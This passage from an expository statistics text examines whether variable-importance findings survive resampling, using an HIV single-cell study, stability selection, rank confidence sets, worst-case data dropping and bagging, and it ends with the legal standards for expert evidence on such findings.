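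Donnelly and colleagues used 74,031 of these cells. They classed the top 10 percent by HIV activity as high, kept all 7,307 of those, and added 7,307 others at random, for a total of 14,614. They kept the 100 measurements, out of thousands, that individually best separated high cells from low ones. Their models were decision trees of depth at most 3, and the margin was 0.075.

Over 738 bootstrap samples, the gene LINC00486 ranked first, and its importance was above zero in 78.4 percent of the distribution. It produces an RNA molecule but no protein, and the researchers knew of no earlier work linking it to HIV. The top ten also included PDE4D, HNRNPA2B1 and MALAT1, which others had already linked to HIV, and the researchers count this as support for their method.

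That support is hard to weigh without a comparison with randomly chosen genes. Researchers have studied HIV so intensively that many of the 100 candidates may have some published connection to it, in which case ten chosen at random would also include several. The breast cancer gene lists looked less impressive after Venet, Dumont and Detours compared them with random ones.

LINC00486 had also come up before. Ashokkumar and colleagues fitted 2,258 small decision trees to the data, and it was among the three variables that the trees used most often. This is weak confirmation, because the two studies share authors, a type of model and, it seems, the same cells. (The 74,031 cells match the four fifths of the data that the earlier study had set aside for training.)

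### What the 78.4 percent measures

For the same gene, the MCR range included zero in 96.2 percent of the bootstrap samples. Donnelly and colleagues present this as a failure of MCR, because they could not use it to determine whether the gene was important. But the two figures are compatible, because most good trees used LINC00486 while in nearly every sample at least one good tree did not. Donnelly and colleagues go too far when they describe RID as strong evidence that the gene is "necessary for good models", since the good trees that didn't use it show that it usually isn't.

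The gene might look more necessary under a stricter definition of a good tree. With a margin of 0.075, a tree could misclassify nearly 1,100 more cells than the best tree of the same size and still count as good.

The 78.4 percent also depends on how many similar trees the set contains. Suppose two genes, A and B, are equally good for the first split. If a tree that starts with A can use any of eight genes in a minor lower split, but a tree that starts with B can use only two, there are ten good trees and A is in at least 80 percent of them. A leads because its tree has more variations, though the data may contain no more evidence for A than for B.

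The figure also does not measure the size of the effect. When a tree splits on a variable, shuffling that variable nearly always makes the tree at least slightly worse on the records used to fit it. An importance above zero therefore means little more than that the tree uses the gene, and a gene that many trees use for a small improvement could rank first. Since RID provides the whole distribution, an analyst could instead rank genes by how often shuffling them raises the error by at least one percentage point.

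Donnelly and colleagues emphasize that most of the 100 variables had very low importance, which narrows the search for biologists. Much of this result follows from the choice of model. A tree of depth 3 has at most seven splits, so it can use at most seven variables. Since the importance of LINC00486 is above zero in 78 percent of the distribution, the other 99 variables can be above zero in at most about 6 percent of it on average, whatever the data look like.

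They describe selecting the 100 variables as part of preparing the data, so the selection came before the resampling. RID therefore treats the list of candidates as fixed, although lists like this one changed a lot in the breast cancer studies. The selection may be more stable here because there are thousands of cells, but it would still discard a gene that matters only in combination with another.

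### From good models to the true process

Donnelly and colleagues want RID to describe the process that generated the data, in addition to the models. They prove that it does as the number of bootstrap samples grows and the good models' errors approach those of the true process. For this proof, they assume that a set of models close to the true process in error is also close to it in variable importance.

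They prove that this holds for linear regression and additive models when importance is measured by the coefficients, the data are unlimited, and the true process is of the same type as the models. They do not prove it for decision trees, which they used for the HIV data.

Correlated variables are the main threat to the assumption. If two genes have identical values in the data, a model that uses one has the same error as a model that uses the other, but the two models assign the genes different importance. The proof for linear regression excludes this case because it requires a single best model. When variables are nearly identical, like the highly correlated arrests and convictions, the assumption can hold in the limit and still be of little help. Genes in the same cell often rise and fall together, but the variables in the four simulated processes are unrelated, so the good results from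 those simulations don't test how correlation affects the assumption.

RID also works only with types of model for which a computer can find every good model. In 2023 that meant decision trees, linear models and their close relatives. Even with shallow trees and 100 variables, each bootstrap sample of the HIV data took about 52 minutes. All 738 samples would have taken 27 days on one machine, but up to 40 machines ran in parallel. With 50 variables, the time fell to about seven minutes per sample. Speed was the stated reason for cutting the data to 100 variables, and newer algorithms for decision trees should allow more variables.

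### Fourteen thousand cells from two people

The bootstrap treats the 14,614 cells as independent records, although they came from only two people. Cells from one person share that person's genes and medical history, and here they also grew under the same laboratory conditions. Biologists use the term pseudoreplication for counting repeated measurements of one subject as separate subjects. Every bootstrap sample draws on the same two donors, so the bootstrap can't show how the ranking would change with other people.

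Suppose a gene's correlation with HIV activity differs between people with a standard deviation of $\tau$. If an analyst measures it in $n$ cells from $D$ donors, with equal numbers from each, and averages over the donors, the variance of the result is roughly

$$\frac{\tau^2}{D} + \frac{1}{n} .$$

Resampling cells captures only the second term. The table uses $\tau = 0.05$, a made-up but modest value.

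| Donors | Cells | Standard deviation when resampling cells | Standard deviation with new donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14,614 | 0.008 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 146,140 | 0.003 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 14,614 | 0.008 | 0.014 |

With two donors, resampling cells understates the uncertainty more than fourfold. Ten times as many cells would hardly reduce the true uncertainty, but would make the bootstrap estimate of it much smaller.

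Ashokkumar and colleagues found 2,437 genes whose activity was significantly correlated with HIV's in the first donor and 1,204 in the second. About a third of the second donor's correlated genes were not among the first donor's, even though the first donor had supplied twice as many cells. MALAT1, one of the known genes that RID ranked highly, was correlated with HIV activity in the second donor but not in the first.

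On the other hand, models trained on one donor predicted HIV activity well in the other, which Ashokkumar and colleagues take as a sign of biological reproducibility. This is good evidence that the predictions carry over between these two people but, as with the breast cancer lists, weaker evidence that the gene ranking does.

Pooling the donors can also make some genes look more important than they are. One of the drugs raised HIV activity less in the second donor, so the donors may have contributed different shares of the cells with high HIV activity. A gene that was more active in one donor would then help to predict which cells had high HIV activity, even if it had no connection with HIV within either donor.

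The usual remedy is to resample donors instead of cells, but with two donors, half of the bootstrap samples would contain only one person. A simpler check would be to run RID on each donor's data separately, rather than combining the two as the published analysis does, and see whether LINC00486 ranks first both times. Disagreement would be more informative than agreement, which would be only modest evidence with two donors.

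### Has anyone tested LINC00486?

Permutation importance has no sign, so the ranking doesn't show whether LINC00486 would activate HIV or suppress it. It also can't show that the gene affects HIV at all. Ashokkumar and colleagues acknowledge that the drugs might switch on some genes and the virus separately, in which case those genes would correlate with HIV activity without influencing it.

Donnelly and colleagues suggest a mechanism, citing research on another virus, Epstein–Barr, in which LINC00486 activated NF-κB, a protein known to regulate HIV. *Mechanisms and Research Progress of LncRNA-Mediated Regulation of Viral Infections* describes a similar link, in which a different non-coding RNA, NKILA, holds HIV back by inhibiting NF-κB. But Donnelly and colleagues state that LINC00486 enhances Epstein–Barr infection, whereas the title of the study they cite contains the phrase "EBV eradication".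 The gene database of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information records low expression for LINC00486 in its reference data. Single-cell methods often miss weakly expressed genes, so a first step would be to confirm the measurement by another technique.

A brief literature search found no report of a laboratory test of LINC00486 in HIV infection, but work on other genes shows what such a test would involve. According to *Role of long noncoding RNA in regulating HIV infection*, depleting the non-coding RNA AK130181 made HIV more active in human immune cells, and raising the RNA's level reduced viral replication. Silencing it also reactivated HIV in resting cells taken from patients. Because researchers changed the RNA's level directly, these results are evidence that it affects HIV and of the direction of that effect.

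An easier step is to look for the same association in more people. *Potent latency reversal by Tat RNA-containing nanoparticle enables multi-omic analysis* did this for another candidate, LINC02964. Its level rose about sixfold after cells from three uninfected donors were infected. In three people with active HIV, it was on average 141 times higher in cells producing viral protein than in cells that weren't. Six people is still a small sample, but the data behind LINC00486 came from two.

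Even intervening on a gene can have different effects in different cells. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested two genes from their own analysis. Suppressing GATA3 in a cell line cut the share of cells that responded to one of the drugs from 36.9 to 30.8 percent, and removing it from donors' cells also weakened the response. Suppressing FOXP1 in the cell line raised the share of cells with active virus from about 2 to 8 percent, but removing it from donors' cells slightly reduced HIV activity.

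### Variables that nobody measured

RID can use only the variables in the data. In the HIV study, those were measurements of RNA and DNA, which did not include, for example, where in a cell's genome the virus had inserted itself. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, a 2025 paper by three members of the RID team and a colleague, extends the use of Rashomon sets to missing variables. Its method, UNIVERSE, gives a range for how important a variable would be if the analyst had measured everything relevant.

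Suppose the missing variable is the drug that each cell received, and a different rule predicts HIV activity best under each drug. An analyst who doesn't know the drugs can't find these rules directly. But if each rule has an error of at most $\epsilon_{\text{unobs}}$ when applied to all the cells together, then all of them are somewhere among the models with errors that low. The analyst can therefore collect every such model and take the lowest and highest importance:

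$$\Big[\min_{f \in \mathcal{R}} \Phi_j(f) - \tau_j - \alpha,\ \ \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}} \Phi_j(f) + \tau_j + \alpha\Big] .$$

Here $\Phi_j(f)$ is the importance of variable $j$ to model $f$, and $\alpha$ allows for sampling error in measuring it. The limit for the set $\mathcal{R}$ is somewhat above $\epsilon_{\text{unobs}}$ to allow for sampling error and the penalty on complex models. The term $\tau_j$ (unrelated to the $\tau$ for donors) is needed because a variable's importance to one drug's rule may differ between the cells that received that drug and the rest.

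The analyst has to supply both $\epsilon_{\text{unobs}}$ and $\tau_j$, and can't estimate either from the data because they depend on something nobody recorded. The tests of UNIVERSE avoided this difficulty by giving the method the true values of both. They used four real datasets, including COMPAS records for 6,907 people, and split each one in half. A separate tree, using different variables, generated the outcomes in each half, and the method's input didn't include which half a record came from. The ranges contained the true importance at least 80 percent of the time, as intended, with samples from 100 to 500,000 records. These results confirm the mathematics, but they don't show how well an analyst could guess the two values.

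An application to FICO's loan data shows how much the guess matters. A risk score that banks often buy from outside agencies is important to every nearly optimal tree. The best tree misclassifies about 29 percent of applicants. If the analyst allows for a missing variable, such as income, whose separate rules misclassify about 32 percent, the range of the risk score's importance reaches zero, even with $\tau_j = 0$. The paper concludes that other information "could easily replace" the score, which is too strong, because the result shows only that the data can't rule out a replacement. To test one, somebody would have to collect income or another candidate variable and fit the models again.

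Nobody appears to have applied UNIVERSE to the HIV data. Its range for LINC00486 would very probably include zero, since the MCR range nearly always did, even without allowing for missing variables. UNIVERSE also assumes that records are independent, so, like RID, it would treat the 14,614 cells from two people as independent.

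## Tests of whether an importance finding survives resampling

The HIV study drew 738 bootstrap samples of cells, although the main doubt about its ranking was whether other people's cells would give the same one. Before resampling anything, an analyst has to decide what the finding claims and what a new study would change. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write the finding as a statement that is either true or false in any one dataset, such as "gene A is in the top three on permutation importance".
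2. Choose the unit to resample, which should be whatever a new study would collect afresh.
3. Resample many times and repeat the whole analysis each time, including any selection of variables.
4. Report the share of resamples in which the statement holds, along with their number and size.

The statement being tested should be specific, such as "gene A is in the top three", because "gene A matters" is too vague to be proved wrong. If possible, it should also be written before anyone sees the data. An analyst who notices that A came third and then tests "A is in the top three" on resamples of the same records will overestimate the finding's stability, because the resamples reflect any chance patterns in those records that helped A rank third. One remedy is to write the statement using half of the records and test it on the other half.

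*Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* treats a top-$k$ finding as a hypothesis and counts the share of runs that reproduce the same $k$ variables. It then converts that share into log odds relative to a prior probability of $1/2^k$. If 80 of 100 runs reproduce the finding, the result is 3.3 for a top three and 8.3 for a top ten. The plain share is easier to interpret. The runs repeat only the random part of an explanation method, for one prediction by one trained model, so even a share of 100 percent would not show whether the finding holds on new data.

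The right unit to resample is often larger than a single record. In the death penalty data it would be the state, with all its years kept together, and in the HIV data it would be the donor.

Pure noise can look stable if variable selection isn't repeated in each resample. Suppose an analyst starts with 1,000 genes unrelated to the outcome, picks the ten most correlated with it in the sample, and then bootstraps a model of those ten. They remain the top ten in every resample because the other 990 are never considered. Bootstrap samples also contain copies of the same record. If the analyst splits one into training and test sets, copies can land in both, which inflates the test accuracy of a flexible model that memorizes them. Testing on the records left out of the bootstrap sample avoids this, as does subsampling.

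The size of the subsamples matters more than their number. Random halves of a dataset vary about as much as bootstrap samples do, but subsamples of 90 percent vary only a third as much, so a ranking can look stable under them and still change in a new study. If a finding holds in 80 percent of resamples, that share has a standard error of 4 percentage points with 100 resamples and 1.3 points with 1,000. The share also needs to be compared with what chance would produce. If all five variables in an analysis are useless, each will still rank in the top three about 60 percent of the time. For more complicated findings, shuffling the outcome and rerunning the whole analysis gives the benchmark.

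### Bootstrap intervals and near-ties

The simplest summary of the resamples is an interval that contains the middle 95 percent of a variable's importance scores. This works reasonably well for scores that change smoothly with the data, such as the coefficients of a regression with many more records than variables, but badly for scores that change abruptly. In the example of two nearly tied blood tests, the importance of test A in a single tree is either about 0.30 or 0, and an interval from 0 to 0.30 hides the fact that no scores fall in between.

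Ranks always jump, and near a tie the bootstrap can be badly misleading about them. Suppose A and B are equally important in the population, and the estimated difference between them has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the difference in the analyst's data is $D$, the bootstrap differences scatter around $D$ instead of around zero, so A outranks B in a share

$$\Phi(D/\sigma)$$

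of the bootstrap samples, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Since $D$ is itself a random draw with standard deviation $\sigma$, this share is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100 percent. In one dataset out of ten, A will outrank B in at least 90 percent of the bootstrap samples, though new datasets would favour A only half the time. More records don't help, because $D$ and $\sigma$ shrink together.

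With many variables the error is larger, because the analyst usually looks at the one ranked first. Suppose 100 variables are equally important and their estimates have independent errors. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average by luck alone. That variable's rank over bootstrap samples averages about 8th, with a 95 percent interval from 1st to roughly 35th. In a new dataset it is equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 100th, so it has about a 65 percent chance of ranking below 35th. For the same reason, the breast cancer gene lists overlapped much more between bootstrap samples than between separate groups of patients.

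### Confidence sets for ranks

A safer method is to compare the variables in pairs and work out which ranks the comparisons allow. The analyst computes an interval for the difference in importance between every two variables, and makes the intervals wide enough for all of them to be correct at once in 95 percent of datasets. A variable's highest possible rank is one more than the number of variables clearly above it, and its lowest is the total number of variables minus the number clearly below it.

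Suppose there are five variables, which make ten pairs, and the difference in importance between the variables in each pair has a standard error of 0.02. If the 5 percent allowance for error is divided equally among the pairs, a difference must be at least 2.81 standard errors, or 0.056, to count as clear.

| Variable | Importance | Clearly above it | Clearly below it | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
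| A | 0.30 | None | D, E | 1 to 3 |
| B | 0.29 | None | D, E | 1 to 3 |
| C | 0.25 | None | E | 1 to 4 |
| D | 0.20 | A, B | E | 3 to 4 |
| E | 0.12 | A, B, C, D | None | 5 |

The data support "A is in the top three" with 95 percent confidence, but not "A is first". Exact ties are not a problem, because the method errs only if it separates two tied variables, which it rarely does.

The sets get wide when there are many variables. Comparing every pair among 1,000 variables takes 499,500 comparisons, and two variables have to differ by about 5.3 standard errors for the gap to be clear. An analyst who cares only about variable A can compare it with just the other 999, which lowers the required gap to about 4.1 standard errors. The standard errors also have to include the variation from retraining, unless the question is about one trained model.

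### Exact tests for one trained model

For some purposes one model is enough, such as when a bank wants to know what its current credit score relies on. *AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2026) tests each variable on records that the model did not train on. The test replaces the variable's value with a neutral one, such as its average in the training data, and measures how much the prediction error rises for each record. For a yes/no variable, it switches the value to the other one. If the variable doesn't help, the median rise should be zero or less, so the error should rise for at most half of the records. For a useless variable, the probability that the error rises for 540 or more of 1,000 records is at most about 0.6 percent.

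This sign test gives exact p-values at any sample size and confidence intervals for the median rise in error. It needs no retraining, so it is practical for large models. In simulations, it found relevant variables about as well as established alternatives and flagged fewer irrelevant ones, using a small fraction of the computation.

However, the p-value applies to one trained model. In the arrests example, two regressions were equally accurate, but one didn't use convictions and the other didn't use arrests. The test would correctly find strong evidence that arrests matter to the first model and none that they matter to the second. A small p-value therefore doesn't show that the variable would matter after retraining on new records.

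Because it uses the median, the test can also miss a variable that matters for only a minority of records. Suppose a model uses blood pressure only when it is above 180, which is true of 10 percent of patients. Replacing everyone's blood pressure with an average of 130 leaves the other 90 percent of predictions unchanged, so the median rise is zero and the test misses the effect. Permutation importance, which averages over all the records, would detect it.

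### Stability selection

Geneticists often want a short list of variables with few useless ones on it, rather than a ranking. Meinshausen and Bühlmann designed stability selection for this purpose in *Stability Selection* (2008).

Stability selection works with any procedure that selects variables, such as the Lasso. The analyst draws a random half of the records, uses the procedure to select $q$ variables, and repeats this about 100 times. The final list contains every variable selected in at least a share $\pi$ of the halves, where $\pi$ is usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

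With $p$ variables in total, the expected number $V$ of useless variables on the list satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p} .$$

With 1,000 variables, 20 selected per run and a threshold of 0.8, the bound is $400/(0.6 \times 1000) = 0.67$. If the procedure does no worse than guessing, it selects a given useless variable in at most $20/1000$, or 2 percent, of random halves. Two halves with no records in common are independent, so it selects that variable in both at most 0.04 percent of the time. A variable selected in 80 percent of all halves must be selected in both members of at least 60 percent of such pairs. For a useless variable, the chance of this is at most $0.0004/0.6$, or 0.067 percent, and summing over 1,000 variables gives 0.67.

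| Selected per run, out of 1,000 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

The bound depends much more on how many variables each run selects than on the threshold. It limits the average number of false selections, and *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) points out that this average can be above one. A bound of 0.67 allows up to a 67 percent chance of at least one false selection. Bringing that chance below 5 percent at a threshold of 0.8 means selecting at most five variables per run.

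Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried stability selection on 115 samples of a bacterium, with 4,088 genes as possible predictors of its vitamin production. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so they knew the shuffled genes had no predictive value. An ordinary Lasso tuned for prediction kept 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, four of the six unshuffled genes ranked ahead of every shuffled gene, and all six did when they also varied the Lasso's penalties at random.

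That experiment did not test the hardest case, a useless gene correlated with one of the six real ones, because shuffling removed any such correlation. The bound assumes that useless variables are exchangeable, which implies that the procedure is equally likely to select any of them. A useless gene that closely tracks a real one violates this assumption. If the Lasso selects each of ten such genes in 85 percent of the halves, all ten will probably be on the final list, regardless of the bound.

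Statisticians disagree about how serious this is. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) calls the assumptions "unachievable in practice" and predicts more problems when the procedure selects variables in groups. *High-Dimensional Inference* (2014) describes exchangeability as restrictive but probably far from necessary, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that the bound worked well on real data. Rajen Shah and Richard Samworth removed the exchangeability assumption in *Variable selection with error control* (2011) by changing the definition of an error. Their bound limits the number of listed variables that the procedure would rarely select from a random half-size sample, in this case less than 2 percent of the time. The new bound is more reliable but gives a weaker guarantee, because a gene that is correlated with a relevant one doesn't count as an error.

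When relevant variables are close substitutes for each other, all of them can miss the threshold, as the two blood tests did when it was 60 percent. To address this, Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest counting how often the procedure selects at least one variable from a related set. For the two blood tests, that would be 100 percent of the time.

### Deleting the most damaging records

Resampling shows how an importance estimate changes as typical records enter or leave the sample, but it can miss a handful of decisive ones. Berk found the eleven state-years behind the deterrence estimate because he knew to look for high numbers of executions, but in most datasets nobody knows which records to check. Testing every possible set is impractical. With 400 records, there are over a billion ways to remove four, and testing them all at one second each would take more than 33 years.

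Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, replaced the search with an approximation. Each record starts with a weight of 1. They calculate how fast the estimate $\hat\theta$ changes as the weight $w_i$ of record $i$ changes, which gives an influence score $\psi_i$, and approximate the effect of removing a set $R$ by adding up the scores:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{without } R} - \hat\theta \approx -\sum_{i \in R} \psi_i, \qquad \psi_i = \frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial w_i} .$$

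The most damaging set of a given size is then the records with the most extreme scores in one direction. The last step is to refit the model without those records. If the conclusion changes, the result is definitely sensitive to them, even if the approximation was rough.

They applied this to several well-known economic experiments. In one, Oregon used a lottery to offer places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The original study found that coverage improved all seven health measures it examined, with most p-values well below 0.01. Another experiment expanded access to small loans in Mexico, and a third gave cash to poor Mexican households.

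| Finding | Estimate (standard error) | Records removed to change the sign | Records removed for a significant opposite result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid and not being depressed | 0.078 (0.025) | 123 (0.53%) | 220 (0.95%) |
| Medicaid and not being in poor health | 0.099 (0.018) | 155 (0.66%) | 219 (0.94%) |
| Small loans and business profit | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 (0.01%) | 15 (0.09%) |
| Cash and poor households' consumption, last period | 33.9 (4.5) | 697 (6.6%) | 986 (9.4%) |

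In the loan experiment, removing one household out of 16,561 changed the sign of the estimated effect on profit. The estimate was already indistinguishable from zero, so this matters less than the fact that removing 15 households produces a statistically significant benefit.

How much should the Medicaid result worry anyone? This is a harsh test, because it removes people precisely because they support the finding. Suppose 5,100 out of 10,000 voters prefer one candidate. Removing 201 of that candidate's supporters, or 2 percent of the sample, reverses the lead, yet about 98 percent of new samples would show the same leader if the true support is 51 percent. From the analysis by Broderick and colleagues, one can work out that removing the worst 1 percent of $n$ records shifts an estimate by about

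$$0.027\,\sqrt{n}$$

standard errors, if the influence scores are roughly bell-shaped. That is 0.8 standard errors with 1,000 records, 4 with 23,000 (about the size of the Medicaid survey) and 27 with a million. In a very large study, a coefficient 20 standard errors from zero could therefore still change sign.

Sampling noise shrinks as a study grows, but sensitivity to dropping 1 percent of the people doesn't, because 1 percent of a larger study is more people. This sensitivity depends on how large the effect is compared with the variation between individuals. Broderick and colleagues don't recommend discarding sensitive results, but suggest treating them as less likely to apply to somewhat different populations, or to hold up if the people missing from the data were not missing at random.

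The same formula gives a rough check on the race coefficient in ProPublica's regression of COMPAS scores. Removing the 61 of 6,172 defendants who raise the coefficient most would lower it by about 2.1 standard errors, from 0.477 to roughly 0.33. A small group of defendants therefore probably doesn't account for the finding, though this doesn't settle the arguments about age bins and missing inputs.

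### When the approximation misses the decisive records

The approximation predictably underestimates the effect of removing an extreme record that lies almost on the fitted line. For a linear regression, a record's influence score is its distance from the line multiplied by a measure of how unusual its inputs are, so a record very close to the line can get a tiny score even if its inputs are extreme. In the example of 100 state-years, the approximation predicts that removing the record with 20 executions would change the slope by 0.002, but the true change is 0.098.

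An analyst who refits without that record would still discover the problem, because the record has the largest score. This check fails in more extreme data. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, simulated 1,000 points with a slope of −1 and added one point a million units away along both axes, which changed the slope to nearly +1. The approximation identified an ordinary point as the most damaging, rather than the one they had added.

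Several outliers can also mask one another's influence. In a second simulation, ten distant points changed a slope of −0.99 to 0.52. Removing any one of them has little effect while the other nine remain. Adding up the effects of single deletions therefore selects a mixture of outliers and ordinary points, and the slope stays positive after refitting without them. This approximation also failed when the input barely varied among the ordinary points, so that the outliers determined the slope.

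In all these failures, the method makes a finding look more robust than it is. A simple alternative, which removes the most damaging record, refits the model and repeats, passed every test in the paper. It takes longer but is still fast for a linear regression. It can fail on data constructed to defeat it, though Huang, Burt and colleagues found no realistic example of this.

Researchers have since extended worst-case deletion from single estimates to rankings, though of language models rather than variables. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. To test whether the set of top $k$ models is fragile, they pair each model in the top $k$ with each model outside it, starting with the closest pairs, and look for a small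 set of votes whose removal would swap the two. Removing two of the 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first. In both votes, the second-placed model had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

In some rankings built from bootstrap intervals, a model that had been alone in first place also lost that position after a few deletions. By contrast, changing the leader on MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes. The number of votes matters less than the gap between the leaders and the quality of each comparison.

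An analyst could test "A is in the top three" in the same way, by looking for records whose removal would swap A with the variable in fourth place. This is straightforward for regression coefficients, which change smoothly with the weights. A decision tree or a random forest has no useful derivative, because its splits jump from one variable to another, so the analyst would have to delete records and refit. Checking the removal of each record on its own takes as many refits as there are records.

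### Averaging as protection against single records

Instead of testing for instability, an analyst can use a procedure that limits it. Averaging over many resamples, known as bagging, does this for any model whose output has a fixed range. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, call a procedure $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-stable if deleting a record changes the output by more than $\varepsilon$ for at most a share $\delta$ of the records. For outputs between 0 and 1, they prove that averaging over all subsamples containing a share $p$ of the $n$ records achieves this whenever

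$$\delta\,\varepsilon^2 \ge \frac{1}{4(n-1)} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p} .$$

Here $p$ is the subsample's share of the records, not the number of variables. The proof makes no assumptions about the data or the model. They also show that, without such assumptions, no bound can be better by more than a constant factor.

The theorem is about predictions, but it applies to any output between 0 and 1, so the output can be 1 when A is in the top three and 0 when it isn't. Averaging these outputs over the subsamples gives the share that the four-step procedure reports. With 1,000 records and random halves, deleting a record changes that share by at most 7 percentage points for at least 95 percent of the records. With 100,000 records, the limit is 0.7 points. These limits assume an average over every possible subsample, and using only a few hundred adds noise.

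The protection is much weaker for the most influential record. That record appears in half of the random halves and could decide the result in each of those, so deleting it could change the share by up to 50 points. Soloff and colleagues prove that no tighter limit holds for every model. Smaller subsamples lower this limit, since a record that appears in 5 percent of them can change the share by at most 5 points, but models trained on so few records are usually less accurate.

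The conclusion can be unstable even when the shares are stable, if the analyst names only the variable with the highest share. The inflated argmax, the selection rule discussed with the blood tests, avoids this by reporting nearly tied variables together.

More recently, Ma and Sun studied the effect of deleting variables instead of records. They define feature instability as the average squared change in a model's predictions when it loses one variable. They prove that feature bagging, which trains each model in an ensemble on a random subset of the variables, makes predictions more stable in linear regression and in several tree-like procedures, and that smaller subsets give stronger guarantees. To get most of the benefit, the number of models only needs to grow in proportion to the number of variables.

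Low feature instability means that predictions barely change when a variable is removed. This stability is useful, but it occurs when other variables can replace the removed one, which is also when its importance is most ambiguous. Feature bagging also spreads importance among substitutes, as random forests do with neighbouring genetic variants.

### Why limited data cannot certify stability

Passing all these tests doesn't prove that a ranking is stable. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a record so extreme that it would reverse the ranking in any study of 1,000 people that included it. About 9.5 percent of studies of that size would include such a person. In the other 90.5 percent, the data would look just like data from a population where nobody has such a record.

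This limits every possible test. Suppose an analyst wants a test that wrongly certifies the ranking as stable at most 5 percent of the time in the population with the extreme records. When a sample contains none of those records, the test cannot distinguish the two populations. In the population without extreme records, it can therefore certify the ranking at most $0.05/0.905$, or 5.5 percent, of the time, even if the ranking there is perfectly stable, which makes the test almost useless. The limit disappears only with about 30,000 records, thirty times as many as in a study of 1,000 people, because the chance of missing all the extreme people then falls to 5 percent.

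Researchers can avoid this problem by assuming a limit on how much any one record can affect the result, or by using a method that imposes one. If each record can add at most one error to a variable's count, as in the blood test example, no unseen record can change the result much. Bagging with small subsamples limits each record's influence in a similar way. Without such a limit, a resampling test can show that a finding is unstable, but a pass is evidence only about records like those in the data.

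### Choosing a test

| Question | Test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Would the same analysis of similar people give this finding? | Resample the people, refit everything and report the share | Too favourable if the finding came from the same data |
| Is A more important than B? | Confidence set for ranks | Very wide when there are many variables |
| How many useless variables are on the list? | Stability selection | Useless variables that track real ones can pass |
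| Does this trained model rely on A? | AICO's sign test | Says nothing about other models, and can miss effects on a minority |
| Do other good models rely on A? | Model class reliance, or RID to include resampling | Depends on the chosen margin |
| Could a few records reverse the finding? | Delete the most damaging record, refit and repeat | Harsh on small effects in large studies |
| Did the random seed decide the ranking? | Refit to the same records with several seeds | Gives no information about new records |
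| Would the finding hold in another hospital or county? | Collect data there | No resampling test can replace it |

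## What courts, regulators and journals require of importance findings

Almost nobody is required to show that an importance finding holds when the data are resampled. As of December 2026, the rules of evidence in American federal courts, the European Union's AI Act and the main reporting checklists for prediction models do not require this, though some of them give an opposing lawyer, a regulator or a reviewer grounds to ask for it.

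### Expert evidence at trial

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence (U.S. Code, 2023) covers expert testimony in federal trials, and many states have a similar rule. The side calling an expert must show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

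Courts judge reliability by factors from the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993): whether the technique can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether scientists generally accept it. No single factor is decisive.

Regression coefficients and permutation importance would do well on most of these factors. The error rate is the factor closest to stability. If race drops out of the top three variables in 40 percent of bootstrap samples, an opponent could argue that the judge should hear that figure. But the figure isn't quite an error rate, because nobody knows the true ranking. The official note to the 2023 amendment recommends that judges, where possible, get an estimate of how often a forensic method is wrong. For importance measures, such estimates mostly come from simulations in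 which the analyst chose the true effects.

According to the notes on Rule 702 in the U.S. Code, reliability is a lower standard than correctness, and a judge can admit experts who use competing methods from the same field. Suppose one expert concludes that race is important to a risk score because its regression coefficient is large, while another concludes that race is unimportant because a model without it predicts the score almost as well. A judge would probably let both testify, and the jury would have to work out that they had measured different things.

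The rule is stricter about conclusions. The 2023 amendment emphasizes that an opinion must stay within what the method can support. An expert who fits a model to a company's scores can report how much that model relies on race. To claim that the company's own formula relies on race, the expert also needs evidence that the model and the formula work alike. The same limit applies to an expert for the company who predicts the scores accurately without race and concludes that the formula does not rely on it. Judges can exclude an opinion when they find "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data, and they can consider whether the expert dealt with obvious alternative explanations, such as a badly modelled effect of age.

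A judge is unlikely to ask whether an importance ranking is stable unless a party raises the issue. The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 does not require a finding on reliability if the other side doesn't object, and the rule's notes describe excluding experts as the exception. Under Rule 705, experts can usually state an opinion before disclosing the data behind it, although a lawyer can demand the data in cross-examination. To find out whether the ranking is stable, that lawyer would normally need another expert to rerun the analysis. Rule 706 lets the judge appoint a neutral expert.

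### COMPAS scores at sentencing

Judges mostly use risk scores in proceedings where Rule 702 does not apply. Rule 1101 (University of Iowa, *Article XI. Miscellaneous Rules (Rules 1101-1103)*) exempts sentencing, probation and bail decisions from the federal evidence rules, except those on privilege. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the defendant argued that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* test. The Wisconsin Supreme Court declined to consider the argument because the state's evidence rules do not apply at sentencing.

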